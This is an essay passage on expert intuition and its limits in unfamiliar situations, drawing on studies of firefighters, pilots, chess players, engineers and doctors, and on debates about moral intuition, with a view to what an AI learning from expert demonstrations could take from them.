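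Reputation is not a reliable way to identify skilled people. Researchers who study professionals at work, as Klein does, usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts agreed about who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to actual performance. For this reason, Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* includes superior, reproducible performance in its definition of expertise. Reputation is a better guide for fire commanders than for most professionals, since their colleagues can see how far a fire spread, but much of the evidence for their skill is still the opinion of other firefighters.

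### Noticing an odd situation and doubting a hunch

Professionals would be safer to learn from if they knew where their skill ended, and Kahneman and Klein agree that they partly do. Experts can often tell when a situation doesn't fit any pattern they know, and some physicians are good at sensing when a case needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis.

In Klein's fire study, one officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the centre of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. The officer didn't know why, but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them. The officer credited a sixth sense. The researchers' explanation was that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit the usual pattern.

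People are much worse at judging their own intuitions. A hunch that comes from experience feels the same as one that comes from a mental shortcut, such as answering an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of checking would show that the answer is 5 cents, but about half the students at top American universities get it wrong, as do up to 90% at less selective ones.

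Confidence depends largely on whether a person's information forms a consistent story, so a few weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very sure. When Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt certain that he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

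Klein and Kahneman still differ in emphasis. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that people should treat a gut feeling as important information and then deliberately evaluate it. Kahneman was warier, especially about problems that are unique or nearly so, because experts don't know exactly where their expertise stops. The experts Klein studied may know their limits better than those Kahneman studied. Engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and face consequences for their mistakes, tend to refuse questions outside their field.

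An expert's remark that "something is wrong here" is therefore worth recording when training an AI, but an expert's confidence is a poor reason to give a demonstration more weight. Experts won't always make such a remark, however. The officer in the burning house could notice that the situation didn't fit a familiar pattern, while the chiefs at the World Trade Center had no such mismatch to notice.

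### What counts as feedback on a moral intuition

All these judgments are about something that later happens or doesn't, such as a floor collapsing or an infant developing an infection. Many of the judgments that developers want from people are moral, and it is harder to say what event would show that a moral intuition was right. Validity is a relationship between cues and outcomes, so a moral intuition can have it only if something counts as the outcome.

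Some parts of moral judgment fit the theory well. A nurse deciding how to give a patient bad news is partly predicting how the patient will take it, and learns within minutes whether the prediction was right. After several hundred such conversations, the nurse may have skilled intuition in Simon's full sense. People also learn to apply moral words much as children learn to recognise dogs. Adults correct a child who thinks that keeping a borrowed toy isn't stealing, and the child grows up able to recognise theft in forms the adults never mentioned, including the fraud with the imitated grandson.

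The theory fits less well when people ask whether the standard they were taught is a good one, or how to weigh two standards that conflict. Other people's approval is quick and clear feedback, but it only teaches what those people approve of. A slaveholder surrounded by other slaveholders would have received approval every day. Like the physician in the typhoid ward, he would have been getting feedback that reinforced a mistake. Washing his hands would have exposed the physician's error, but no equally simple test would have settled the matter for the slaveholder's neighbours.

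A person's later regret is another possible signal, but the choice may have changed what they value. Someone who gives up a career to care for a parent may come to value family more, and someone who keeps the career may come to value work more, so each might feel they had chosen well.

Researchers can also measure judgment without any outcome, by checking whether it is consistent. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) used an index based only on patterns within a person's answers, and tried it on mental arithmetic and golf putting. The paper contrasts this with measures of results, such as how many patients a doctor cured. For moral judgment, consistency may be the only one of these that everyone can agree how to measure. It is a weak test, because a court judge who always gave shorter sentences to well-dressed defendants would pass it.

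Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist independently of what people think. If they do, nobody can observe them in a way that gives quick feedback. If they don't, it makes little sense to call a moral intuition valid or invalid until people choose a standard, such as what they would accept after long reflection. Feedback based on that standard would come very late, if at all.

This weakens the analogy between a commander's skill and the values an AI is supposed to learn. Inexperience is a good reason to distrust a commander's prediction about an unfamiliar building, but a weaker reason to distrust the commander's preference for saving the city in the case of the burning laboratory, because that preference never depended on having seen a city lost. So premise 2 has less support as a claim about values than as a claim about predictions.

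By the same reasoning, experience does less to justify trust in moral judgment. Years of watching floors hold or collapse can teach a commander to judge floors reliably, but they can't teach in the same way how much danger a crew should face to save a stranger. An order to go inside combines both judgments, and an AI that copies the order can't tell which one experience has tested.

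## How experts perform in unfamiliar cases

If skilled intuition is recognition, experts should do worse as a situation moves away from what they have practised. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that people judge well *only* where experience has taught them what the cues mean. But an expert might lose a lot of skill in an unfamiliar situation and still judge better than anyone else, in which case an AI could learn from that expert. So it matters how far experts' performance falls, and whether it falls below that of people with no experience to mislead them.

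Psychologists have tested how experts handle unfamiliar cases by changing one feature of a familiar task and measuring how people of known skill then perform. Most of these experiments change either how the task looks or how it works, but not both.

### Familiar problems in an unexpected form

Bushfire experts and airline pilots both did worse when researchers changed only how a problem was presented, even though the cues they needed were still there.

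Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict how bush fires would spread. The physics is complex but well understood, and fires tend to run with the wind and uphill. The experts were usually accurate, but they made large errors when the two main influences, wind and slope, pulled in opposite directions, as when a light wind blows down a steep slope.

In a second experiment, the experts saw identical physical conditions presented either as a wildfire that crews had to control or as a back burn, which crews light on purpose to use up the fuel in a wildfire's path. The experts made opposite predictions in the two contexts and were right in only one, although a fire behaves the same way however it started. Novices' predictions did not depend on the context. Lewandowsky and Kirsner suggest that an expert's knowledge may be divided into separate parts, some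 of which contradict each other.

Experienced firefighters also underestimate how much a fire speeds up as the ground gets steeper. The Bushfire CRC's *Underestimating speed and overestimating distance of a wildfire* attributes this to a habit of expecting steady change. Suppose a fire moves at 1 km/h on flat ground and doubles its speed with every 10 degrees of slope. Someone who has seen it reach 2 km/h at 10 degrees, and assumes it gains another 1 km/h with every further 10 degrees, will expect 4 km/h at 30 degrees, but the fire will move at 8 km/h.

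Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on emergencies that airlines make pilots practise, such as a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. When the emergency happened as it does in training, the pilots responded appropriately and much like one another. When it happened unexpectedly, they responded more slowly and less appropriately, and their responses varied greatly between pilots.

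Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) included such a check. Its 20 airline pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours. They were briefed on the standard stall recovery, practised eight recoveries in a simulator, and then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise. Half of them had the surprise stall first.

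For the expected stall, the experimenters told the pilot that the aircraft would stall at a certain landmark. For the unexpected one, they said that a new part of the session, about illusions of movement, had begun. Just before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale mounted low in the cockpit. While the pilot looked down, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Landman and colleagues then used the simulator's data to check four parts of the recovery.

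| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it, stall expected | Pilots who did it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle before using the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose before correcting a roll strongly | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down firmly enough to avoid late or repeated stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

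No pilot did better when surprised, and 14 did worse. Average response time doubled from 2 seconds to 4, though some of the delay came from looking away. Fear doesn't seem to explain the result, since the pilots rated their anxiety about the same in both stalls and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in each. Landman and colleagues think the pilots first had to replace a wrong idea of what was happening. One pilot said he had been holding a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

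All 20 pilots still recovered without a dangerous loss of height or excess of speed. On average they lost 1,693 feet when surprised and 1,508 when not. In this experiment, surprise made pilots much worse at following the procedure but had a much smaller effect on the outcome of the flight. Many pilots also missed steps in the stall they were expecting, so they had not fully mastered the procedure, and Landman and colleagues can't rule out that full mastery would protect pilots against surprise.

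More varied practice may help. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that a further study comparing predictable and variable simulator training had produced "very promising" results, because pilots who can't predict a session have to work out what is happening. A later experiment (Landman, 2023) had more mixed results. It compared pilots who brought about a stall themselves and felt it develop with pilots who started from a paused stall and recovered at once. In a surprise test, the first group lowered the nose less aggressively but felt more pressed for time, and its advantage in recognising the signs of a stall just missed statistical significance. Some airline pilots now use a set method for collecting themselves after a surprise, and *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of pilots about using it on real flights.

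These experts had the right knowledge but failed to apply it, so premise 2 does not describe their problem very well. The pilots, for example, knew from experience what a stall warning means.

### When the structure changes

Tasks that look familiar but work differently provide better support for Premise 2. The National Academies' *How Experts Differ from Novices* attributes experts' advantage to extensive knowledge of their field rather than to general abilities such as intelligence, so there is little reason to expect the advantage to remain when that knowledge no longer applies.

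Chess positions with the pieces scattered at random are the extreme case, and Chase and Simon's master lost all of a large advantage on them. The philosopher Kilov, in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, cites a similar result from blindfold chess, in which players follow a game without seeing the board: experts lost track of the pieces when the moves were random. But random positions don't come up in real games, and a master might still handle a position that was strange but playable.

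Frensch and Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only how the game looked, as new names for the suits would. Others changed how it was played, as a new rule about who plays first in each round would. According to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, the novices had more trouble with the changes in appearance and the experts had more trouble with the changes to play. Kilov writes that experts generally suffered more than novices from any change of rules, so the two accounts agree about the changes to play.

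The experts still beat the novices at the altered game, even though their performance fell by more. For example, if an expert's score falls from 90 to 70 and a novice's falls from 40 to 35, the expert has lost four times as many points but is still a much better player to copy.

In other cases, experience did leave people worse off than beginners. Kilov cites a study in which expert accountants were less able than novices to apply a new tax law that had made an old rule about deductions obsolete. Kilov also describes professional baseball players who could not hit balls thrown by Jenny Finch, an Olympic softball champion. Finch's ball was larger than a baseball and travelled at about 110 km/h, while these players regularly hit balls travelling at over 150 km/h. But their timing depended on the field and the style of pitching, and both were different.

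Bilalić and colleagues object that such studies don't test experts, because altered bridge is a new game and nobody is yet an expert in it. They make the same point about an experiment in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted glass, since serving drinks is a different skill from judging angles. A more controlled repeat of that experiment found that people with experience serving drinks did better.

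The objection is a good reason not to conclude that expertise makes people inflexible in their own field. It matters less for premise 2, which is about how people perform outside the field they know. In working life, people may also get no notice that conditions have changed. Over a decade, new building materials could change how fires behave, and the commanders who learned on the old buildings would still be giving the orders and training the AI.

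### Whether stronger experts escape a familiar answer

Bilalić and colleagues tested experts within their own field, using the *Einstellung effect*, in which a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After five puzzles that could all be solved by one long method, 64% of people failed a later puzzle that needed a short, simple method, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five.

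The chess version used a position with two ways to win. The smothered mate, a queen sacrifice that young players learn early, forced checkmate in five moves. A less familiar sequence forced it in three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud. Those who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version, which measured how hard the shorter win was to find.

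| Players, strongest first | Number | Found the shorter win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Good club players (Class A) | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Club players (Class B) | 8 | not tested | 13% |
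| Average players (Class C) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

Most of the chess masters and candidate masters missed the shorter win when a familiar smothered mate was also possible, although all of them could find it otherwise. The familiar solution lowered their performance to about that of players rated three standard deviations below them, whom they would normally beat almost every time.

Other experts didn't expect this. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve strong players and asked how many people at each level would spot the quicker win. Their predictions were 86% for international masters, 74% for masters and 59% for candidate masters. If experts overestimate their colleagues this much, a developer can't rely on them to identify which demonstrations to distrust.

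A second experiment asked 36 new players for the best move in more ordinary positions. In the four difficult positions, the international masters and grandmasters found it 92% of the time, the masters 69% and the candidate masters 35%. In one of these positions, the familiar move lost the game by force, and only 13% of the candidate masters avoided it.

The strongest players had two advantages. They saw the best move at once about half the time, which suggests that it was more familiar to them. They also did better when they didn't see it immediately. On the three positions where anyone saw the best move at once, the strongest players later found it in 11 of the 12 cases where they had missed it at first. The masters did so in 13 of 24 cases, and the candidate masters in 11 of 32.

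The third experiment is also the most relevant to premise 3, because the meaning of a cue changed during it. Bilalić and colleagues recruited twelve specialists in one line of play and showed them three positions. A standard plan worked in the first. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, and all the specialists knew that this ruled out the plan. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most of the players thought of the plan and dismissed it, but the best ones disliked their other options enough to go back and examine it properly.

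So greater expertise brought more flexibility. Bilalić and colleagues offer the same explanation for the bushfire study, in which one senior expert correctly answered a problem that misled all the others. This is good evidence against the view that long experience makes people rigid, but only weak evidence against premise 2. The grandmasters had probably met the less familiar patterns more often, and Bilalić and colleagues conclude that knowledge is essential to flexible behaviour. The third position is the best counterexample, because the specialists all knew the standard positions and most still failed. But it involved only twelve people and a change of two or three pieces in an opening they had studied for years.

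### Adaptive expertise

Some people may be good at new situations more generally. Hatano and Inagaki introduced this idea in 1986, when they distinguished routine expertise from *adaptive expertise*, the ability to keep performing at an expert level when the task changes. Both kinds of expert perform equally well in familiar situations, but adaptive experts also know why and when their methods work, so they can alter a method or invent one. For example, dough rises too fast in a mountain town, so a baker who only follows a good recipe may fail there, while one who knows that gas expands more in thin air can use less yeast.

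If many professionals had this ability, premise 2 would be doubtful, because they could judge well in situations where they had learned no cues. Research doesn't yet establish how many have it or how far it extends. Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2014), in *How experts deal with novel situations*, found 124 articles on the subject and kept 21 that measured adaptive expertise in realistic conditions and studied what contributes to it. Ten of these studies were done at work, six in education and five in simulations.

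One way to measure adaptability is to train people on a task and then give them a harder version, or a problem the training didn't cover. Few of these studies used a framework to decide how the new task should differ from the old one. Another way is to ask people, or their colleagues, how adaptable they are. The most widely used questionnaire covers eight kinds of behaviour, including handling emergencies, coping with stress and getting on with people from other cultures. Such questionnaires produce reasonably consistent scores, with reliabilities from 0.76 to 0.97, but they could still be measuring something other than adaptability, such as confidence.

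The participants in this research also need not be experts in the sense used so far. Researchers studying expert performance select people with a record of superior results, while those studying adaptive expertise ideally look for people with some years of work experience. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues concluded that researchers agreed little on what makes a situation novel or how much novelty an adaptive expert can handle.

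Later reviews have not settled either question. Reviewers use "adaptability", "adaptive skill", "adaptive performance" and similar terms without clearly distinguishing them. They disagree about whether the ability is specific to one field or carries over to others, and some argue that the concept is unnecessary because all real expertise includes some ability to adapt. They also count very different things as change, from a task that is new to one student to an event that is new to the whole world. Success at a task that is new to one student tells us little about how people handle events that are new to everyone, which are the main concern of premise 2.

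When American airspace was suddenly closed on September 11, 2001, air traffic controllers had to bring down every aircraft in the country at once, which none of them had ever done. According to the 9/11 Commission, about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident. The task still consisted of landing aeroplanes, which each controller did every day, and the aeroplanes behaved as usual. The fire chiefs at the World Trade Center that morning could not rely on the steel to behave as usual.

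An order to clear the sky also had an obvious measure of success. Experiments need one too, so researchers can learn little from them about situations where people have no settled standard. They can score a chess move or a stall recovery, but there is no agreed way to score a commander's decision to risk a crew to save frozen bodies.

Training in moral reasoning may not help people do better in unfamiliar cases. Kilov doubts that philosophers have thinking tools that work on any subject, because experts in other fields reason well only about material they know. Kilov infers this from how surgeons and chess players perform, and does not test philosophers on unfamiliar questions. The experiments therefore leave open whether moral judgment is as narrow as other skills.

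### What a recording would reveal

The experts in these studies failed in one of three ways. Some didn't notice that the situation called for a different response, some noticed but recalled the wrong one, and some had none to recall. An AI that learns from recordings needs to distinguish these failures from good judgment.

A single recording may not show that the demonstrator missed something. The candidate masters who missed the shorter checkmate still gave a winning move and could explain it. They didn't rush, since they spent about 8 seconds looking for something better after seeing the smothered mate, and the grandmasters needed only about 7 to find it. Comparing the candidate masters with each other wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because all eleven made it. An AI could discover it by comparing them with grandmasters or by running a chess program. No such check was available at the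 World Trade Center until the first tower fell.

The bushfire experts' mistake would be visible only when recordings were compared. An AI given their predictions, along with the wind and slope, would find opposite answers to physically identical problems. If the records also included whether each fire was described as a back burn or a wildfire, the AI could fit every answer by learning that the two obey different physics. Without that description, the contradictions would look like random error, and the AI might settle on an average that no expert believed. A developer could find the cause by showing experts the same fire under both descriptions, as Lewandowsky and Kirsner did.

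When people notice the problem but recall the wrong response, a good recording contains much more evidence. A research summary published by EASA, the European aviation regulator, describes startled or surprised pilots abandoning well-learned procedures for the first thing that comes to mind. In Landman and colleagues' simulator, such lapses appeared as late or badly ordered control movements, which a computer script could detect. The script worked because regulators had already written down the correct recovery. An AI that had only the recordings might mistake rolling the wings level first for another acceptable way to recover from a stall.

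Casner's pilots acted much alike when they expected an emergency and very differently from one another when they didn't. Widely varying responses to the same situation would therefore be a useful warning that some of the demonstrators may have been struggling.

An AI might avoid this failure altogether. The pilots gave their best demonstrations in the stalls they expected, and unexpected stalls required the same recovery. An AI that learned from the expected stalls to respond to airspeed and the angle of the wings could make the right movements in an unexpected one, because it would have no prior expectation to abandon. It would fail if it had learned to rely on a cue that occurs only in expected stalls, such as an instructor's announcement. The argument's conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for cases where experts know the right response but surprise interferes with it, because their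 calmer behaviour shows the AI what to do.

When people don't know how to respond, it is often obvious at the time. A full recording of the oil pumping station fire in Klein's study would include the delays, the arguments and the calls to consultants, and an AI could learn that these were signs that nobody knew how to solve the problem. The imaginary fire service, however, recorded only situations and orders, so its records would not show that a commander had spent an hour asking engineers for advice and then guessed.

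## Whether deliberate analysis does better than intuition

The main objection to premise 2 is that people can reason through cases they don't recognise. An engineer can work out how much load a steel column will carry at 600 degrees without having been in a burning building. *Analysis* is slow, stepwise reasoning that a person can state and someone else can check. If analysis works where recognition fails, people can give an AI good guidance about some situations they have never experienced.

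Experiments comparing analysis with intuition have had mixed results. Most use problems that are hard or unusual but still within the person's field, so they test the objection only indirectly.

### From intuition to analysis

Psychologists have often defined intuition by what it lacks, as judgment without calculation or explicit method. Kenneth Hammond, who studied expert judgment at the University of Colorado, wanted a fuller description, and he didn't think every judgment had to be one or the other. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, place judgments on a continuum with these two ends:

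| | Intuition | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency from case to case | Low | High |
| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Awareness of how one reached the answer | Low | High |
| Way of combining information | A rough weighted average | A principle specific to the task |
| Errors | Mostly moderate, spread around the right answer | Few, but large |
| Confidence | In the answer more than the method | In the method more than the answer |

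Many judgments fall between intuition and analysis, in what Hammond called *quasi-rationality*, or common sense. A fire commander who feels that a roof is spongy, and then works out how long the fire has been burning beneath it, uses both.

Tasks have a place on the continuum too. A task encourages intuition when it presents many overlapping cues at once, people must judge them by eye, and nobody has a rule for combining them. It encourages analysis when it has a few measured cues and a known rule for combining them. Hammond predicted that people would be most accurate when their way of thinking matched the task.

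### Twenty-one engineers and forty roads

Earlier researchers had mostly compared people's intuitions with the answers from a correct formula, applied without mistakes. Intuition can't do better in that comparison, because the formula's answers are the standard. Hammond and colleagues instead compared each person's intuition with the same person's attempt at analysis, including any mistakes. They also published the work as a journal article, *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (1987).

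Twenty-one highway engineers each gave about 20 hours to the study. They judged the beauty, safety and capacity of 40 rural roads in Colorado in three ways. First they watched film strips and rated the roads from 1 to 10. At least a week later they judged the same roads from bar graphs, each showing eight to ten features such as lane width. Finally they wrote formulas for calculating the beauty, safety and capacity of any such road. The researchers measured accuracy by correlating each engineer's answers with an outside standard.

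| Judgment | Standard | Engineers whose formula was their most accurate method | Engineers who made a slip in their formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Ratings by 91 citizens | 18 of 21 | 8 |
| Safety | Accident rate over seven years | 10 of 21 | 7 |
| Capacity | Official highway manual | 9 of 20 | 9 |

Hammond and colleagues stress that analysis often did worse than another method, even on capacity, for which the engineers' profession has an official procedure. But if the three methods had been equally good, analysis would have come first for about seven engineers on each judgment. It came first for more than that on every one, so the results slightly favour analysis.

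Small mistakes in some of the formulas caused very large errors. One engineer meant to give the less important safety cues a weight of 0.08 each but wrote 0.8, so they counted most. His predicted accident rates were off by 44 on average, on a scale he had meant to run from 0 to 32. Another engineer put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, and his answers had a correlation of −0.57 with the right ones. When the researchers corrected that and a smaller mistake, the correlation rose to 0.88, and he went from the least accurate engineer on capacity to the most accurate.

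Quick judgments had a different weakness because the engineers weighed the cues unevenly from one road to the next. Hammond and colleagues estimated how well each engineer would have done with both the formula slips and this unevenness removed. In these estimates, the formula for beauty lost to another method for 14 of the 21 engineers, up from 3. Most of the formula's advantage had come from applying one rule in the same way to every road.

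The researchers had expected intuition to do best on beauty. The engineers had never tried to calculate it, and they had no theory of what makes a road beautiful. Fifteen of them added up the listed features, giving some more weight than others. The citizens' ratings followed a sum of this kind almost exactly, so even rough weights gave accurate answers.

This is some evidence against premise 2, since analysis gave the engineers their best answers on the task they knew least about. The evidence is limited because the engineers had already judged the same 40 roads twice before they wrote the formulas. The average taste of 91 people may also be unusually easy to predict with an additive formula.

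Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a simple weighted formula to each clinician's judgments. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it did not have the clinician's inconsistency. An AI trained on someone's quick judgments might outdo that person for the same reason, but it would keep every mistake the person made consistently.

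### Slowing down over a diagnosis

Doctors often recognise a disease at once, but sometimes a case fits no familiar pattern. Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, asked 42 residents (doctors in specialist training) to diagnose 16 cases, some simple and some complex. The residents used quick judgment for some cases and structured reflection for others. Reflection made no difference to accuracy on the simple cases but improved it on the complex, unusual ones. Mamede and colleagues concluded that reflection may be most useful when a case is uncertain or unique.

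Other researchers found little or no benefit. In a trial published in 2014, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told one group of residents to work as quickly as possible and another to be careful and thorough. The careful group spent about 20 seconds longer on each case, and both groups diagnosed about 45% of the cases correctly. Sandra Monteiro and colleagues reported in 2015 that telling doctors to hurry or slow down made no difference to their accuracy, but experience did.

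These results may conflict less than they seem to, because doctors who are told only to take more time aren't told what to do with it. In structured reflection, they compare alternative diagnoses and look for evidence against the one they favour. *From Classroom to Clinic* (2025) describes a study in which 79 residents saw cases that came with a suggested diagnosis. Reflection reduced how often they accepted a misleading suggestion from 25.9% to 17.6%. When the suggestion was right, reflection raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%.

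Even structured reflection seems to help little without relevant knowledge. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found that neither a short nor a long version made students more accurate than their first impressions. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes another study in which medical students reflected on their first diagnoses and revised them, with minimal gains in accuracy. It also reports an experiment by Mamede's team in which conscious deliberation helped residents with complex cases but made students worse. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) describes a wider dispute over whether doctors' mistakes come mainly from hasty, biased thinking or from gaps in knowledge. The students' results fit the knowledge explanation better, since someone who has never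 heard of a disease is unlikely to diagnose it by thinking for longer.

Doctors may also reflect without any prompting. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* found that training general practice residents in deliberate reflection made no difference to their accuracy one to three weeks later, and suggests that the difficult cases may have led the untrained residents to reflect anyway. Mamede and Schmidt's (2017) review, *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, found a benefit in some studies but not in others.

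These studies used diseases that medicine already understands, so the cases were at most new to a particular resident. The studies show that people who have the relevant knowledge can sometimes use analysis to reach answers that recognition misses, but they don't show what happens when nobody has that knowledge.

### First moves and considered moves

In chess, researchers can see whether further thought improves an answer, because computers can score every move. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which players thought aloud for up to five minutes about each position. Both the stronger and the weaker players ended up choosing better moves than the first ones they mentioned, especially in difficult positions.

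| | Kept the first move, easy positions | Kept the first move, difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

*Intuition in chess* points out that players typically spend a couple of minutes taking in a position before proposing a move. The "first" moves may therefore already include some analysis, in which case the experiment understates how much analysis adds.

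The strongest chess players might depend less on deliberate analysis. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), 34 players had 15 seconds to choose a move, then 45 seconds to list alternatives and four more minutes to think. The extra time helped the weaker players but not the ten masters. But the experiment used only four positions, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave the same positions to 92 players, most of them weaker. Their first ideas were no better than the alternatives they listed afterwards, so a first idea may deserve special trust only when it comes from a very strong player.

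Vidulich and Tsang's own evidence suggests that even grandmasters need time to think. They compared 104 pairs of tournament games in which the same opponents played once at about three minutes a move and once at about 7.5 seconds. A chess program measured how much worse each move was than the best available. The average loss nearly doubled in the fast games, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn per move, and 18 of the 20 grandmasters did worse. These complete games between some of the world's best players are stronger evidence than four positions on paper.

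Players still need intuition to recognize when to stop and think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* notes that competitive players train their intuition to identify the critical positions where time is worth spending. A fire chief to whom a high-rise fire looks ordinary has no obvious reason to calculate the strength of the steel.

### What analysis needs, and how it fails

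The results from Hammond's engineers fit the idea that analysis fails less often than intuition but more badly, while the results from chess do not. Vidulich and Tsang examined 11 world championship matches and found that moves made in under a minute included the fewest blunders but the largest ones. Slower moves included more blunders partly because players think longest about the hardest positions.

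The engineers and the chess players also used their analysis differently. An engineer wrote one formula and applied it to every road, so a misplaced decimal point spoiled all 40 answers. A chess player works out one move, sees the opponent's reply and thinks again. The large errors seem to come less from slow thinking than from turning a thought into a general rule without checking the results. The engineer who wrote 0.8 could have caught his mistake by trying the formula on a road or two, since many of its answers must have been far off his own scale. An AI that learned a mistaken rule from someone's analysis could likewise repeat the mistake in thousands of situations.

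Analysis doesn't always need a correct causal model. The engineers had no such model for beauty. A formula that weighted every safety cue equally still predicted accident rates fairly well, as long as it had the direction of each cue right. But the engineers were judging a familiar type of road, and their profession already knew from experience which features to measure.

Outside that experience, predictions depend much more on a causal model. A firefighter who knows that a bush fire doubles its speed with every 10 degrees of slope can predict its speed on a 30-degree slope without having seen one there, provided that the rule holds on slopes that steep. The World Trade Center's designers also used analysis, but they left out burning fuel, and more careful arithmetic would not have corrected that omission.

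People who know the right rule don't always use it. Kahneman and Klein recall a 1971 study in which expert statisticians and methodologists said what sample sizes they would choose for realistic experiments. They relied on intuition and chose badly, although they certainly knew how to calculate the answer and two of them had written statistics textbooks. A developer who wants a statistician's analysis therefore has to ask for the calculation, because the statistician's opinion may be only a hunch.

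So premise 2 is too strong on questions of fact. People can judge situations they have never experienced well if a sound theory covers the case and they realise they need it. The theory usually rests on somebody's experience, such as years of testing steel in furnaces, but not necessarily that of the person giving the order.

### Greene's argument about unfamiliar moral problems

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, has argued that people should also use analysis for unfamiliar moral problems. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he compares the mind to a camera. A camera's automatic settings are quick and suit common scenes, while its manual mode is slow but flexible.

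1. Automatic moral responses work well only if experience has shaped them. The experience may be genetic (through natural selection), cultural or personal.
2. Some moral problems are unfamiliar, in the sense that people have too little of any of these kinds of experience with them. Greene expects to find such problems where new technology, or contact between cultures, has changed how people live.
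3. It would be a "cognitive miracle" if automatic responses were reliable on problems of this sort.
4. Conscious reasoning is more flexible and can deal with problems that experience has not prepared people for.

*Conclusion:* on unfamiliar problems, people should rely less on automatic responses and more on reasoning.

The first three steps closely resemble the worry about commanders and skyscrapers. The fourth is Greene's way out of it.

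In one example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone on a footbridge drops a large man onto the track, which will kill him. In experiments by Greene and colleagues, 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand, while 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. The man dies and the five live in both versions. Greene concludes that people have an automatic alarm against using physical force on others, and that this alarm is useful in daily life but responds here to something that shouldn't matter.

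Greene's advice applies to the earlier bank example. Experience supports the feeling that advising a worried friend to move her savings is harmless. Nobody has learned from experience how to feel about the same advice given ten million times, but anyone can see the danger by multiplying one withdrawal by ten million.

Premise 1 is open to doubt. Natural selection favours responses that lead to more descendants, and a culture rewards responses that its members approve of, whether or not those responses are right. Automatic responses might therefore be unreliable on familiar problems too, as they were for slaveholders. That would weaken the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar problems, but it wouldn't make intuition any more reliable on the unfamiliar ones. Premise 4 also needs separate support, because reasoning could be no better than intuition even if intuition is unreliable.

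### Railton's reply, and where reasoning gets its inputs

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton says he thinks the camera's automatic settings are a poor comparison for intuition, because they are fixed, while human feelings change with experience. Research on learning in people and other animals suggests that the brain builds a model of its surroundings, uses it to estimate the value and risk of possible actions, and revises it when events turn out differently than expected. Feelings bring these estimates to a person's attention. A lawyer may sense halfway through a speech that she is losing the jury, and change course before she can say what she noticed. Her feeling may well be right even though no jury has heard that speech before.

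If moral intuition works like this, it could handle a new case without a miracle, since a good model gives sensible predictions about cases it wasn't built from. Railton also doubts that people's reaction to the footbridge is a simple alarm about pushing. When he polled his students on other versions, most disapproved of beckoning a man onto the track, which takes no force, but most approved of pushing a man onto a suicide bomber to save the other passengers on a bus. Because these were informal classroom polls, they don't refute Greene's experiments, but they do suggest that people respond to more than physical force, perhaps including what sort of person would do such a thing and whether others could trust them.

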